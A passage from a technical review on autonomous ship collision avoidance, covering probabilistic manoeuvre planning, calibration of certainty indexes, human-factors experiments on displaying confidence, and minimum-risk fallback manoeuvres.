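| Other vessel | If own ship turns to 030° | If own ship slows to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
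| Holds course and speed | 1.72 miles after 16 minutes | 2.06 miles after 25 minutes |
| Slows to 6 knots | 0.63 miles after 22 minutes | 0.21 miles after 42 minutes |
| Turns 30° to port | 0.21 miles after 15 minutes | 0.21 miles after 22 minutes |

If the other vessel turns to port, both plans lead to the same near miss. But if own ship has slowed down, it has seven more minutes to correct the problem, so slowing should be given a higher probability of ending safely. The probabilities in the next table are invented and allow for such corrections.

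| Other vessel | P(h) at first | P(h) later | P(safe) if own ship turns | P(safe) if own ship slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Slows to 6 knots | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Turns 30° to port | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

At first, the turn comes out ahead:

- turn: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.966
- slowing: 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.07 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.950

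Now suppose the radar shows the other vessel's course beginning to swing to port. Say that this observation is 15 times as likely if the vessel is turning as if it is holding its course, and about twice as likely if it is slowing. Multiplying the first probabilities by these factors and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The order of the plans is then reversed:

- turn: 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.804
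- slowing: 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.872

Weaker evidence is enough to produce the change. If the chance of the other vessel slowing stays at 7 per cent, the two plans become equally safe when the chance of a port turn reaches 8 per cent. Few designers could say whether the true figure for a given strait is 3 per cent or 8.

*Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (Tengesdal, 2020) describes a planner that weighs several possible intentions of the other vessel, and found that this led to safer decisions in simulations. The simulations assumed that the other vessel's next waypoint and the rate at which vessels follow the traffic rules were known, but at sea the planner would have to estimate both. *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario-based MPC* (Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen, 2020) builds the probability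 of collision into the planner itself. This is better than only displaying the probability, because the planner can then account for uncertainty when it chooses a manoeuvre.

### A high preference among bad plans

A planner that calculates only costs has no probability of safety to show. A designer might be tempted to convert the costs into percentages with a *softmax*, a standard formula that gives every candidate a positive share and makes the shares add up to 100 per cent:

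share of plan i = exp(−cost of i) / sum of exp(−cost) over all plans

If three plans have costs of 10, 14 and 20, the second and third have weights of exp(−4) = 0.0183 and exp(−10) = 0.00005 relative to the first. The lowest-cost plan's share of the total weight is 1 / 1.0184, or 98 per cent.

If every cost rises by 100, to 110, 114 and 120, the share is still 98 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between costs. The extra 100 points could mean that every plan now leads to a near miss, but an operator who reads "98" as the chance of safety would be reassured.

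The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to the traffic. If the designer divides all the costs by ten, it falls from 98 to 49 per cent, although the ranking stays the same. If the planner adds a fourth candidate almost identical to the best one, such as a turn of 31 degrees instead of 30, the two split the share and each gets about 49.5 per cent.

The designer's weights also have a large effect. With the invented costs from the crossing encounter, the starboard turn's ten-point lead over slowing gives it a share above 99.99 per cent. With the lower penalty for lost speed, which puts slowing two points ahead, the turn's share drops to 12 per cent. A figure this sensitive to a designer's preference should not appear as a percentage. The display could instead show "Slowing down scores almost as well", which is as informative and harder to mistake for a chance of passing safely.

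### Calibration

If a certainty index is given as a probability, researchers can measure how wrong it is. The index is calibrated if the stated certainty matches how often the system is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the plans marked 90 per cent should keep a safe distance. Researchers check this by grouping past plans by their index and comparing each group's average index with the share of its plans that kept a safe distance.

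The Brier score summarises in one number how close the stated probabilities were to the outcomes. It is the average of (p − o)² over all plans, where p is the stated probability that a plan is safe, and o is 1 if the plan was safe and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better.

Suppose that 90 of 100 plans are safe, and compare three ways of rating them:

| Index | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
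| 0.98 for every plan | No | 0.096 |
| 0.90 for every plan | Yes | 0.090 |
| 0.975 for 80 plans, of which 78 are safe, and 0.60 for 20 plans, of which 12 are safe | Yes | 0.068 |

Calibration alone does not make an index useful to an operator. The index that always reads 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but it never changes, so it cannot show which plans the operator should check more closely. The last index is better because it separates those plans from the rest.

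The Brier score also barely separates indexes near the top of the scale, where a collision-avoidance system's readings would usually be. If one plan in 100 fails, an index that always reads 100 per cent scores 0.0100, and one that always reads 99 per cent scores 0.0099, even though a reading of 100 per cent means that failure is impossible. For such systems, counting the failures among highly rated plans is more useful.

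### Why high certainty takes many trials

Highly rated plans rarely fail, so estimating their failure rate takes many runs. If a system's true failure rate is q, the chance that it completes 150 independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)¹⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.0198. If all 150 runs succeed, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent. That is only just enough evidence to support an index of 98.

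One failure raises the number of runs needed for the same claim to 236. Supporting an index of 99.9 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the encounters the ship will meet. A hundred runs of one crossing, with the other vessel moved slightly each time, are closer to one test than to a hundred. Simulation makes it easy to do many runs, but if the simulated vessels follow the same list of behaviours the planner uses, the test can't reveal that the list is wrong.

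Records from real voyages make the system's plans look better than they are. If the operator overrides a plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and the overridden plans are probably the worst ones. A bad plan can also end well because the other vessel got out of the way. In addition, each record comes from particular waters and a particular version of the software, so the system's success in open-water crossings is weak evidence of how it will perform in a narrow fjord. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* treats the validation of such self-assessments as an open question.

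### Situations outside the model

All the probabilities so far depend on a list of vessels and a list of behaviours. A fishing boat that the software has not detected is on neither list, so own ship could be heading straight for it with an index of 0.966 even if the calculation was correct. More samples would not help, because they reduce only the random error in the probabilities for the traffic that the software has included. In the Danish simulations, the method drew 100,000 samples for each result, which reduces the random error in a probability of 0.4 to about 0.0015.

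A display can at least avoid giving such situations a high score. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) uses the bottom of its confidence scale to mean that some aspect of the task is completely outside the machine's competence. On a ship, it would be better to replace the number with "outside tested conditions" in such cases. A low number would suggest that the system had assessed the risks, which it can't do for conditions it doesn't represent.

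The designer can program some of the triggers, such as a failed camera, more vessels than the tests included, or a radar echo that matches no vessel on the list. The software can also compare its recent predictions with what happened. Three minutes after turning 30 degrees, a vessel moving at 12 knots is 0.31 miles from where it would have been on its old course. If a vessel is that far from its predicted position, the list of behaviours or their probabilities may be wrong, and an index computed from them should not stay at 97.

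*Staying on Spec* takes another approach, using reachable sets instead of probabilities for the other vessel's movements. A reachable set contains the positions that a vessel could get to within a given time. A plan that stays clear of the whole set needs no estimate of how likely a port turn is. However, the set grows quickly with time, and over 16 minutes it would cover most of the water that own ship could use. The method also depends on having detected the vessel.

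### Numbers, bands, words and colours

A number is compact and easy to compare, but it can look more exact than it is. It can also make different options look nearly the same. In the first calculation for the crossing encounter, the turn has an index of 97 and slowing has 95, but the turn fails 34 times in 1,000 and slowing fails 50 times, about one and a half times as often.

A band shows how precisely the figure is known. If the designer knows only that the chance of the other vessel turning to port is between 1 and 10 per cent, the probability that turning is safe lies between 92 and 98 per cent, and the probability that slowing is safe lies between 93 and 96 per cent. The bands overlap, so the system has no good reason to prefer either plan on safety alone. The wider band for turning also shows that its safety depends more on what the other vessel does, which single figures would not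 show. However, the operator has to read four numbers instead of two.

Words such as "high" and "low" take less time to read than numbers, but they need fixed limits. If "high" starts at 95 per cent, a plan whose certainty wavers between 94.9 and 95.1 per cent will keep changing its label as the planner reruns, although nothing important has happened. The designer could prevent this by requiring a larger change before the label switches. Words are also better than numbers for explaining why the system is uncertain. An operator who reads "crossing, possibly head-on" knows to check the other vessel's heading, which would not be clear from "classification 51 per cent".

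Operators can read colours and shapes at a glance. Zhang and colleagues describe one design that shows the safety margin under current sensor noise as a progress bar or as a heatmap on the chart, and another that colours CPA and TCPA on a five-step scale from no hazard to extreme danger. Both designs show danger or safety margins. A designer who also wants to show certainty needs to keep it distinct, because the system can be certain about a dangerous encounter and unsure about a harmless one. Green already marks a detected object in one of the displays described earlier and a manoeuvre that follows the COLREGs in another. Giving colour a third meaning would invite mistakes, so line thickness or a shaded margin around the track is probably a better way to show certainty.

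For the proposed turn, a useful line might read, "Crossing, own ship gives way. Passes at 1.7 miles, or 0.2 if the other vessel turns 30° to port." This contains no index, but it shows the operator which behaviour would spoil the plan, so they can watch for it on the radar. A percentage could go beside it once enough trials support one, provided the label states what it is the probability of.

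## How people respond to displayed certainty

A percentage beside the plan is useful only if it helps operators make better decisions. In the closest test for ships, showing a confidence figure brought no benefit. Experiments with uncrewed vehicles suggest some reasons why, and some conditions under which a figure might help.

### A simplified ship-collision task

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) reduce collision avoidance to a single choice. The participant controls a ship on a screen while another ship approaches. After 16 seconds, a decision aid called Caskade recommends a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The participant then has eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. The participant cannot slow down, and cannot change the turn afterwards. Six seconds later, the participant sees a score for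 safety, efficiency and obedience to the collision regulations. Safety is measured by the passing distance in pixels.

Wickens and colleagues had used an earlier version of the task in 2020. Their aid was right 87 per cent of the time, but people followed it only 71 per cent of the time. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when people followed the advice as when they rejected it. People were most reluctant to turn left, because the researchers had taught them to turn right and pass behind the other ship.

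A qualified navigator would share that reluctance. A left turn usually takes the give-way vessel ahead of the other ship, which Rule 15 discourages. Some of the "non-compliance" in this task would therefore be good seamanship on a real ship.

### Explaining the aid beforehand

The first experiment in the 2025 paper tested whether people would follow the aid more often if they knew what it took into account. Seventy-two psychology students each worked through 40 scenarios online. The ship had to turn in 32 of the scenarios, and the aid recommended the correct direction in 28 of those.

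For each direction, the aid added up three equally weighted penalties, for a smaller passing distance, for departing from the original heading and for turning left. It recommended the direction with the lower total. The instructions named these factors but did not give the formula. They also described the aid as reliable but imperfect.

| When the aid was right | It recommended left | It recommended right |
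|---|---|---|
| Students followed the advice | 61% | 82% |
| Passing distance if they followed it | 50.9 pixels | 63.2 pixels |
| Passing distance if they rejected it | 42.7 pixels | 24.3 pixels |

Overall, the students followed correct turn advice 72 per cent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation raised compliance, mainly with left turns, because students knew that the aid's advice took the rule into account and still went against it.

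The evidence for this is weak. Every student received the explanation, so the only comparison is with the people in the 2020 study, who used a different aid. The new aid penalised left turns, so it would recommend one only when the other advantages were large, which alone could have made its left-turn advice easier to accept. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the earlier study, with overall compliance at both 71 and 66 per cent and compliance with left-turn advice at both 63 and 48 per cent. If the higher figures are correct, the explanation made almost no difference.

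The paper is also inconsistent about safety, first reporting an improvement on the earlier study and then reporting that passing distances were equivalent. Explaining the aid beforehand is still sensible because it takes no time during an encounter, but this experiment does not show how much it helps.

The students also had trouble recognising bad advice. They followed wrong recommendations 68 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than correct ones.

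### A confidence figure beside each recommendation

The second experiment used 56 students and a less reliable aid, which was right in 24 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Only half the students saw a percentage beside each recommendation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) first reported this experiment in a shorter form in *When Transparency Fails*.

The percentage depended on how hard the scenario was. A scenario was hard if turning left and turning right would lead to similar passing distances, and the researchers made the aid fail more often in those cases. The last two columns of the table combine both groups of students.

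| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Aid was right | Students followed it | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% | 50.3 pixels |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% | 47.4 pixels |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% | 45.9 pixels |

Students relied on the aid less in hard scenarios, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more there because their own judgement was least useful. The researchers think the students learned from the scores that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems, and may also have been overconfident in their own ability.

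The figure itself made no significant difference to any of the results:

| | With the figure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice overall | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Followed correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Passing distance when the aid was right | 50.0 pixels | 47.8 pixels |
| Trust in the aid, out of 10 | 7.24 | 8.10 |

A Bayesian test found the data on overall compliance about three times as likely if the figure had no effect as if it had one. For compliance with wrong advice, the ratio was only about two to one, and the students who saw the figure followed wrong advice more often. With about 28 students in each group and eight wrong recommendations per student, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

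Both groups would have done better by always following the aid, which gave the correct direction in 24 of 32 scenarios. If students who rejected a turn took the opposite one, the rates in the table imply about 21 correct choices with the figure and 22 without it.

The safety figures are hard to interpret because wrong advice was safer to follow than to reject, as measured by the distance between ships. When the aid was wrong, the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart if students followed the advice, but only about 21 pixels apart if they rejected it. The researchers defined the right direction by a combination of safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, so a wrong turn could still be safe. But the paper does not explain why rejecting wrong advice led to such close passes.

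### Why the figure may not have helped

The students may already have known what the certainty figure showed. It followed the difficulty of the scenario, which they could partly judge from the ships' positions and their own earlier scores. Compliance fell from easy to hard scenarios, which fits this explanation, but the paper gives those rates only for both groups together. The same decline among the students without the figure would be stronger evidence.

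The figure was also poorly calibrated, ranging from 65 to 80 per cent while the aid's actual success rate ranged from 58 to 100 per cent. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a constant reading of 75 per cent would have scored 0.188 over the 32 scenarios. The figures the students saw scored about 0.176, using the midpoint of each range, and calibrated figures would have scored 0.159. The display therefore gave the students less than half of the possible improvement over a constant reading.

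A more basic problem is that the figure never gave students a reason to choose the other turn. If the aid is 65 per cent sure that right is correct, left has at most a 35 per cent chance, so a student with no other information should still turn right. The figure could only prompt students to look more closely, but they had eight seconds and no further information.

A low confidence figure is more useful when it means the advice is probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right in 89 per cent of cases when its confidence was high and in only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.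 But some who saw it rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct.

In the invented crossing encounter, once the other vessel appears to be turning to port, the probability of safety is 80 per cent for the starboard turn and 87 per cent for slowing down. An operator who sees only "80" beside the turn has reason to worry but doesn't know whether another option is safer. Seeing both figures gives the operator a reason to slow down.

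The participants were also students, who may respond differently from navigators. A navigator could respond to a low certainty figure by checking the other vessel's heading or considering how it might manoeuvre, but a student in this task could do little more than guess. A navigator might also ignore the figure and rely on experience. Newer experiments also rely on students. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which examines whether people should choose how much information to see, used 73 undergraduates in its first experiment.

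### Choosing between two plans for uncrewed vehicles

In studies of uncrewed vehicles, participants see two complete plans, which is closer to the choice between turning and slowing down. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had software recommend a main plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight, the main plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

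More detailed displays helped participants accept the main plan when it was right (correct acceptance) and reject it when it was wrong (correct rejection). The best display introduced both uncertainty and the predicted outcome of each plan, so the benefit could have come entirely from the predictions rather than from showing uncertainty.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, separated the two in a similar base-defence task. The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) compares the displays:

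| Experiment | Simplest display | Next display added | Fullest display added | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Basic plan | Reasoning | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Basic plan and reasoning | Predicted outcome | Uncertainty | Increased |

Participants in both experiments performed best with the fullest display. The review does not report how much of the improvement in the Stowers experiment came from the final step, so it is still unclear how much displaying uncertainty helped. The longer response times are also a drawback when the ship is still approaching another vessel.

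Opinions of displays that showed uncertainty were mixed. Stowers and colleagues reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) that usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, even though performance rose. Bhaskara compares the early results on trust in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (2017). In the Mercado experiment, trust increased only with the display that included uncertainty. In another experiment, where people monitored a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, trust rose when the robot's display included its reasoning but not when it also included uncertainty.

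Showing the squad robot's uncertainty as a halo around the display icons did not improve situation awareness either, according to the 2018 review. People may have had trouble interpreting the halo, or may not have needed it for the task.

The review also describes an experiment in which software suggested new routes for a convoy. When participants had little information of their own, giving the reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age of the fog report removed that benefit. An hour-old report could mean that the fog had cleared or that it had thickened, so knowing the report's age did not help participants decide what to do. A certainty index with no clear meaning could cause the same problem.

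Participants in these experiments had a described alternative and information that the software had not considered, while Caskade's users had neither. A ship's operator may have both. For example, an operator who hears on the radio that the other vessel is about to slow down can reconsider the starboard turn, because the turn would leave much less room once that vessel slows.

### A confidence label tested separately

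Tatasciore and colleagues ran the clearest test of certainty with two plans. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The software recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Plan A was the right choice in 75 per cent of missions.

The experiment separated certainty from other information. Each student used a simple display for half the missions and a detailed one for the other half. The detailed display compared the vehicles and showed how the software had estimated the effects of factors such as rain. About half the students also saw a label that described the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They knew that the labels meant 60 and 90 per cent, and the software was right at those rates, so the labels were calibrated.

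| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A was right | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Correct acceptance | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.5 s | 10.8 s | 11.3 s |

The students clearly used the labels, taking longer and rejecting Plan A more often when the software was only somewhat confident. But this gave them no overall advantage. The rates in the table imply about 85 correct choices in every 100 missions with labels and 84 without. The labels affected how readily students agreed with the software but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

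Displaying high confidence made students worse at catching mistakes. This is a particular concern for ships because the confidence index can stay high when the software has missed a vessel, such as the fishing boat. The operator may then be less likely to check the radar.

The detailed display helped more than the confidence label, mainly by raising correct acceptance from about 86 to 91 per cent. Decisions also became about a second faster. Correct rejection stayed at 72 to 73 per cent. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would lead students to examine the detailed display more closely and catch more errors, but the two did not reinforce each other in this way.

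Other experiments with similar tasks have had mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that Bhaskara, Loft and others found in 2021 that more transparency made people worse at it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the software was before they used it. More detail helped participants reject wrong advice from less reliable software, but not from highly reliable software. They may not have examined the detail closely when they expected the advice to be right.

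This fits the automation conundrum and suggests that ships' operators may pay little attention to the supporting information once a system has proved reliable.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effect of the extra information from the effect of the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to help most when people had to decide without one. This is a reason to keep a recommended manoeuvre on a ship's display, even if the display also gives a certainty figure for each alternative.

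A certainty label might still help people who are doing another task at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that alarms with several levels of likelihood, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", improved performance in experiments where people had a second task, whereas the students in their own study had only one task. An operator who supervises several ships may benefit more from a label that shows which ship to examine first, even if it doesn't improve the decision about that ship's manoeuvre.

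### Trust and compliance

Trust is measured by what people say about a system, and compliance by whether they do what it recommends. The two are related, but neither is a good substitute for the other. The table shows how closely students' trust ratings predicted their compliance in the Caskade experiments.

| Students | Correlation between trust and compliance | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
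| First experiment | 0.45 | 20% |
| Second experiment, with the figure | 0.59 | 35% |
| Second experiment, without the figure | 0.67 | 45% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even in the group where trust and compliance were most strongly correlated, more than half of the variation in compliance was unrelated to trust.

Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found an even weaker connection between trust and dependence. Across its studies, people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Changes in the automation's reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

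Workload is one reason operators' decisions may not match their trust in the system. A busy operator may accept a turn because there is no time to check it, without trusting the system any more than before. An operator who does trust the system may reject a turn because of information the system could not have. A certainty index might therefore increase trust, as measured by a questionnaire, without changing operators' decisions.

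Compliance is closer to what matters, but it also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Suppose two operators each receive 32 recommendations, of which 24 are right, and each follows 24 of them. One follows all the right recommendations and rejects all the wrong ones, while the other follows 18 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Both have a compliance rate of 75 per cent, but the first makes 32 correct decisions and the second makes 20.

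Pharmer and colleagues treat it as a goal that people follow the aid's advice about as often as it is correct. This can be a useful rough check, but the example of the two operators shows why it is not enough. Studies need to report separately how often people correctly accepted advice and how often they correctly rejected it, as well as what they did after rejecting it.

### An experiment for ships

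None of these studies tested calibrated certainty for several manoeuvres with qualified navigators. A bridge-simulator experiment could do so by comparing three displays. All of them would recommend one manoeuvre, show two alternatives and give the reasons and expected passing distances for all three. They would differ only in certainty:

- no certainty figures
- a figure for the recommended manoeuvre only
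- a figure for each of the three manoeuvres

Because everything else would stay the same, any difference in results between the displays would come from the figures. Each figure would have a stated meaning, such as the probability of passing at least 0.5 miles from every other vessel. Researchers would need to check the figures beforehand against many simulated encounters, with the other vessels' behaviour taken from recorded traffic instead of the planner's assumptions.

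The recommended manoeuvre should be the best option in some encounters and worse than an alternative in others. When an alternative is better, the figures should sometimes rate it higher. In other cases, the system should give the wrong manoeuvre a high figure because it has missed a vessel or misinterpreted the encounter. Those cases would test whether a high figure discourages navigators from looking for mistakes.

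Researchers should record correct acceptances, correct rejections, decision times and the final passing distances. They should also record whether a navigator who rejects a bad manoeuvre chooses a good one instead. It would help to measure how often navigators check the system's information. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar measurement with uncrewed vehicles. Trust ratings could be reported separately.

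Some test encounters should give the navigator little time, or require them to deal with another ship at the same time. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested time pressure with uncrewed vehicles, but the effect may differ for people who have handled ships in heavy traffic.

The experiment could be run with a realistic number of navigators. Detecting a rise in correct rejection from 50 to 65 per cent takes about 166 decisions about wrong recommendations for each display, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. That many navigators would provide 170 decisions per display if each judged five wrong recommendations on each one. If a quarter of all recommendations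 were wrong, each navigator would need to judge 60 encounters across three displays, which would take about three hours at three minutes each. This is a rough estimate, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

With errors this frequent, navigators would probably reject more bad advice in the simulator than at sea. If certainty figures did not improve even these navigators' decisions, there would be little reason to put the figures on a ship's display.

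## The minimum-risk manoeuvre as a standing fallback

The students and navigators in these experiments were all at their screens, and all answered. An operator at sea may be busy with another ship, give a wrong answer or lose contact. In the crossing encounter, own ship has to keep clear whether or not anybody approves the turn, so the software needs a manoeuvre it can carry out alone.

Porathe's rule for developers is that the software may ask for advice, and the operator may override it, but the software "must always have a plan". Slow answers are probably the most common reason to need a fallback. Huang and van Gelder (2020), in *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships*, cite research predicting that late responses will be one of the main errors of operators ashore. An operator can also answer promptly but wrongly, for example by choosing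 the port turn, so the software should keep a fallback ready even after the operator answers.

If someone breaches the security of the remote operations centre, commands may still arrive, but the ship can't rely on them. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the ship should then enter a fallback state until a secure centre is available, unless another control location can take over.

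### The manoeuvre and the condition it leads to

A minimum-risk manoeuvre brings a ship to a minimum-risk condition, the state with the lowest attainable risk when normal operation cannot continue. A good avoiding turn does not always achieve this, because it can leave the ship in a poor place to wait for help.

When own ship passes the other vessel, 16 minutes after turning to 030 degrees, it is 1.6 miles east of its planned track and still moving away from it at 6 knots, perhaps towards shallow water or more traffic. An operator would then approve the return to the route. With no operator to do so, the software also needs a state in which the ship can safely remain, such as the original route at reduced speed, a position outside the traffic or an anchorage. The fallback for the crossing encounter therefore consists of the turn and what own ship does once it is clear of the other vessel.

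The lowest attainable risk may still be high. A ship whose engine has failed in deep water can do little except drift and warn others.

### Why stopping is not always safest

Standing still is the obvious minimum-risk condition. Porathe, who took part in the MUNIN project, reports its rule that a ship should stop in a "fail-to-safe" mode if it lost contact with its control centre. The rule is easy to program and test, and it lets people ashore know roughly where to look for the ship.

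Porathe now argues that the ship should do whatever is best in the circumstances. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, it might as well continue for some time and wait for the connection to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for vessels coming up from behind on its starboard side, leave the traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way lanes) and stop outside it. It would then hold its position with thrusters or an anchor, broadcast recorded radio messages and hoist the appropriate signals.

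A calculation supports the concern about stopping in a lane. Suppose own ship is making 12 knots and another ship is two miles behind, making 16 knots. The follower would take 30 minutes to catch up, but only seven and a half if own ship stopped dead. The follower has a duty to keep clear when overtaking, but its crew would have much less time to notice that own ship had stopped.

Continuing across the open ocean is safe only for a while. If own ship is making 12 knots, an oncoming ship 30 miles away at the same speed will reach it in 75 minutes, so own ship has to keep a lookout and be ready to change its plan.

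In the crossing encounter, stopping would work well. The other vessel would cross 4.3 miles ahead of own ship if own ship could stop immediately, and still 3.8 miles ahead if own ship needed half a mile to stop.

Porathe did not test any of these responses, and they require more of the ship than the MUNIN rule does. Stopping is crude but needs the least information, while a ship leaving the lane must first check behind it, which it cannot do if it has lost its radar along with its connection.

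### The latest moment to act

A fallback is useful only while there is room for it. Suppose the designer wants own ship to pass at least one nautical mile from the other vessel. If both ships hold their courses for t minutes, each covers 0.2t miles, and the other vessel's relative position becomes:

**r** = (4.0 − 0.2t, 4.3 − 0.2t)

After a 30-degree turn to starboard, the relative velocity is **v** = (−18, −10.39), which has a length of 20.78 knots. With subscripts for the east and north components, the CPA formula from earlier is equivalent to:

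CPA = |r₁v₂ − r₂v₁| / |**v**|

Putting in the numbers gives:

CPA = [18(4.3 − 0.2t) − 10.39(4.0 − 0.2t)] / 20.78 = 1.724 − 0.0732t

This falls to one mile when t = 0.724 / 0.0732, or 9.9 minutes. The same calculation gives the latest start for other turns. All the figures ignore the time own ship needs to turn.

| Turn to starboard | CPA if begun at once (nautical miles) | Latest start for a CPA of 1 mile (minutes) |
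|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.98 | Already too late |
| 30° | 1.72 | 9.9 |
| 45° | 2.44 | 13.3 |
| 60° | 3.12 | 15.0 |
| 75° | 3.74 | 15.9 |
| 90° | 4.30 | 16.5 |

Slowing to 6 knots keeps the ships at least a mile apart if it starts within 11.8 minutes. Stopping does the same if it starts within 16.5 minutes and the ship stops instantly, or within 14 minutes if the ship needs half a mile to stop. After 17.3 minutes on their original courses, the ships are within a mile of each other.

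The real deadlines are earlier. If the turn takes effect three minutes after the order, the 30-degree turn has to be ordered by 6.9 minutes instead of 9.9. If the other vessel is making 11 knots instead of 12, the deadline is 7.8 minutes even if the turn takes effect instantly. Allowing for both leaves 4.8 minutes, less than a quarter of the 21 minutes the operator seemed to have.

A designer could give the operator more time by choosing a larger turn as the fallback. With the same two allowances, a 60-degree turn can wait until 11.4 minutes. But own ship would then hold its course for more than half the encounter, which is hard to reconcile with the give-way vessel's duty to act early. The other vessel's crew might also conclude that own ship was not going to give way, and manoeuvre their own vessel, as Rule 17 allows. The fallback would then start in a situation the software had not prepared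 for.

### How the options shrink

Some displays mark these deadlines on the traffic picture. Huang and van Gelder describe *action lines*, curves around own ship that show when it has to begin a preset manoeuvre. In the crossing encounter, the other vessel would reach the line for a 30-degree turn at 3.1 miles and the line for a 60-degree turn at 1.6 miles. Action lines can take the ship's handling into account, but Huang and van Gelder consider them unsuitable for encounters with several ships, where a manoeuvre that avoids one ship may create a risk of collision with another.

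Their own measure, *time-varying collision risk*, covers all the ships at once. It is the share of the manoeuvres own ship can still make that would end in a collision:

risk at time t = number of reachable manoeuvres that lead to a collision / number of all reachable manoeuvres

A value of 0 means that every reachable manoeuvre works, and 1 means that none does. The crossing encounter gives a rough illustration if the only choices are the present course and the six turns in the table, and passing within a mile counts as a collision. At the start, two of the seven choices fail, a risk of 0.29. Three fail after ten minutes (0.43), five after 15.5 minutes (0.71), and all seven after 17 minutes (1). The risk rises by only 0.14 in the first ten minutes, then by 0.57 in the next seven. An operator who judged the urgency from the first ten minutes would probably overestimate the time left.

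Huang and van Gelder's calculation also includes the forces that the ship's engine and steering can produce. They simulated an 88-metre ship at 10 knots, with another ship nine minutes away on a collision course, and counted any approach within 0.2 nautical miles as a collision.

| Own ship's available force | Largest change of course | Time-varying collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57° | 0.48 |
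| 30% more | 74° | 0.37 |
| 30% less | 40° | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 90° | 0.16 |

Software that assumes the ship can change course and speed instantly would therefore estimate the risk at a third of its standard value. A mechanical fault can also remove options even when the traffic has not changed, so the software has to recheck its fallback against the ship's condition as well as the positions of other vessels.

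In another set of simulations, the other ship always had the same CPA, TCPA and distance but approached from different directions. The risk was highest when the other ship was directly to one side of own ship. A trigger that uses only CPA and TCPA could therefore act in time in one encounter but too late in another.

Adding ships never reduced the risk. In one example, the risk was 0.42 with one ship and higher with two. A third ship made no difference because every manoeuvre that would have hit it already failed for another reason. Separate warnings for each ship could not show these combined effects.

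The measure has weaknesses as a trigger. It gives a port turn across another ship's bow the same weight as a proper starboard turn, and the simulations assume that other ships hold their course and speed. Huang and van Gelder suggest that operators can freely postpone the evasive action until the risk reaches 1, but by then no fallback works with the ship's existing controller. A safer trigger would act while the stored manoeuvre and at least one other still work.

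### Keeping the fallback ready

The software could keep a fallback ready by repeating a cycle alongside its normal planning:

1. Compute a manoeuvre that clears the traffic and a condition in which the ship can remain afterwards.
2. Check that the ship can still carry it out, given its engine, steering and sensors, the depth of water and the other vessels.
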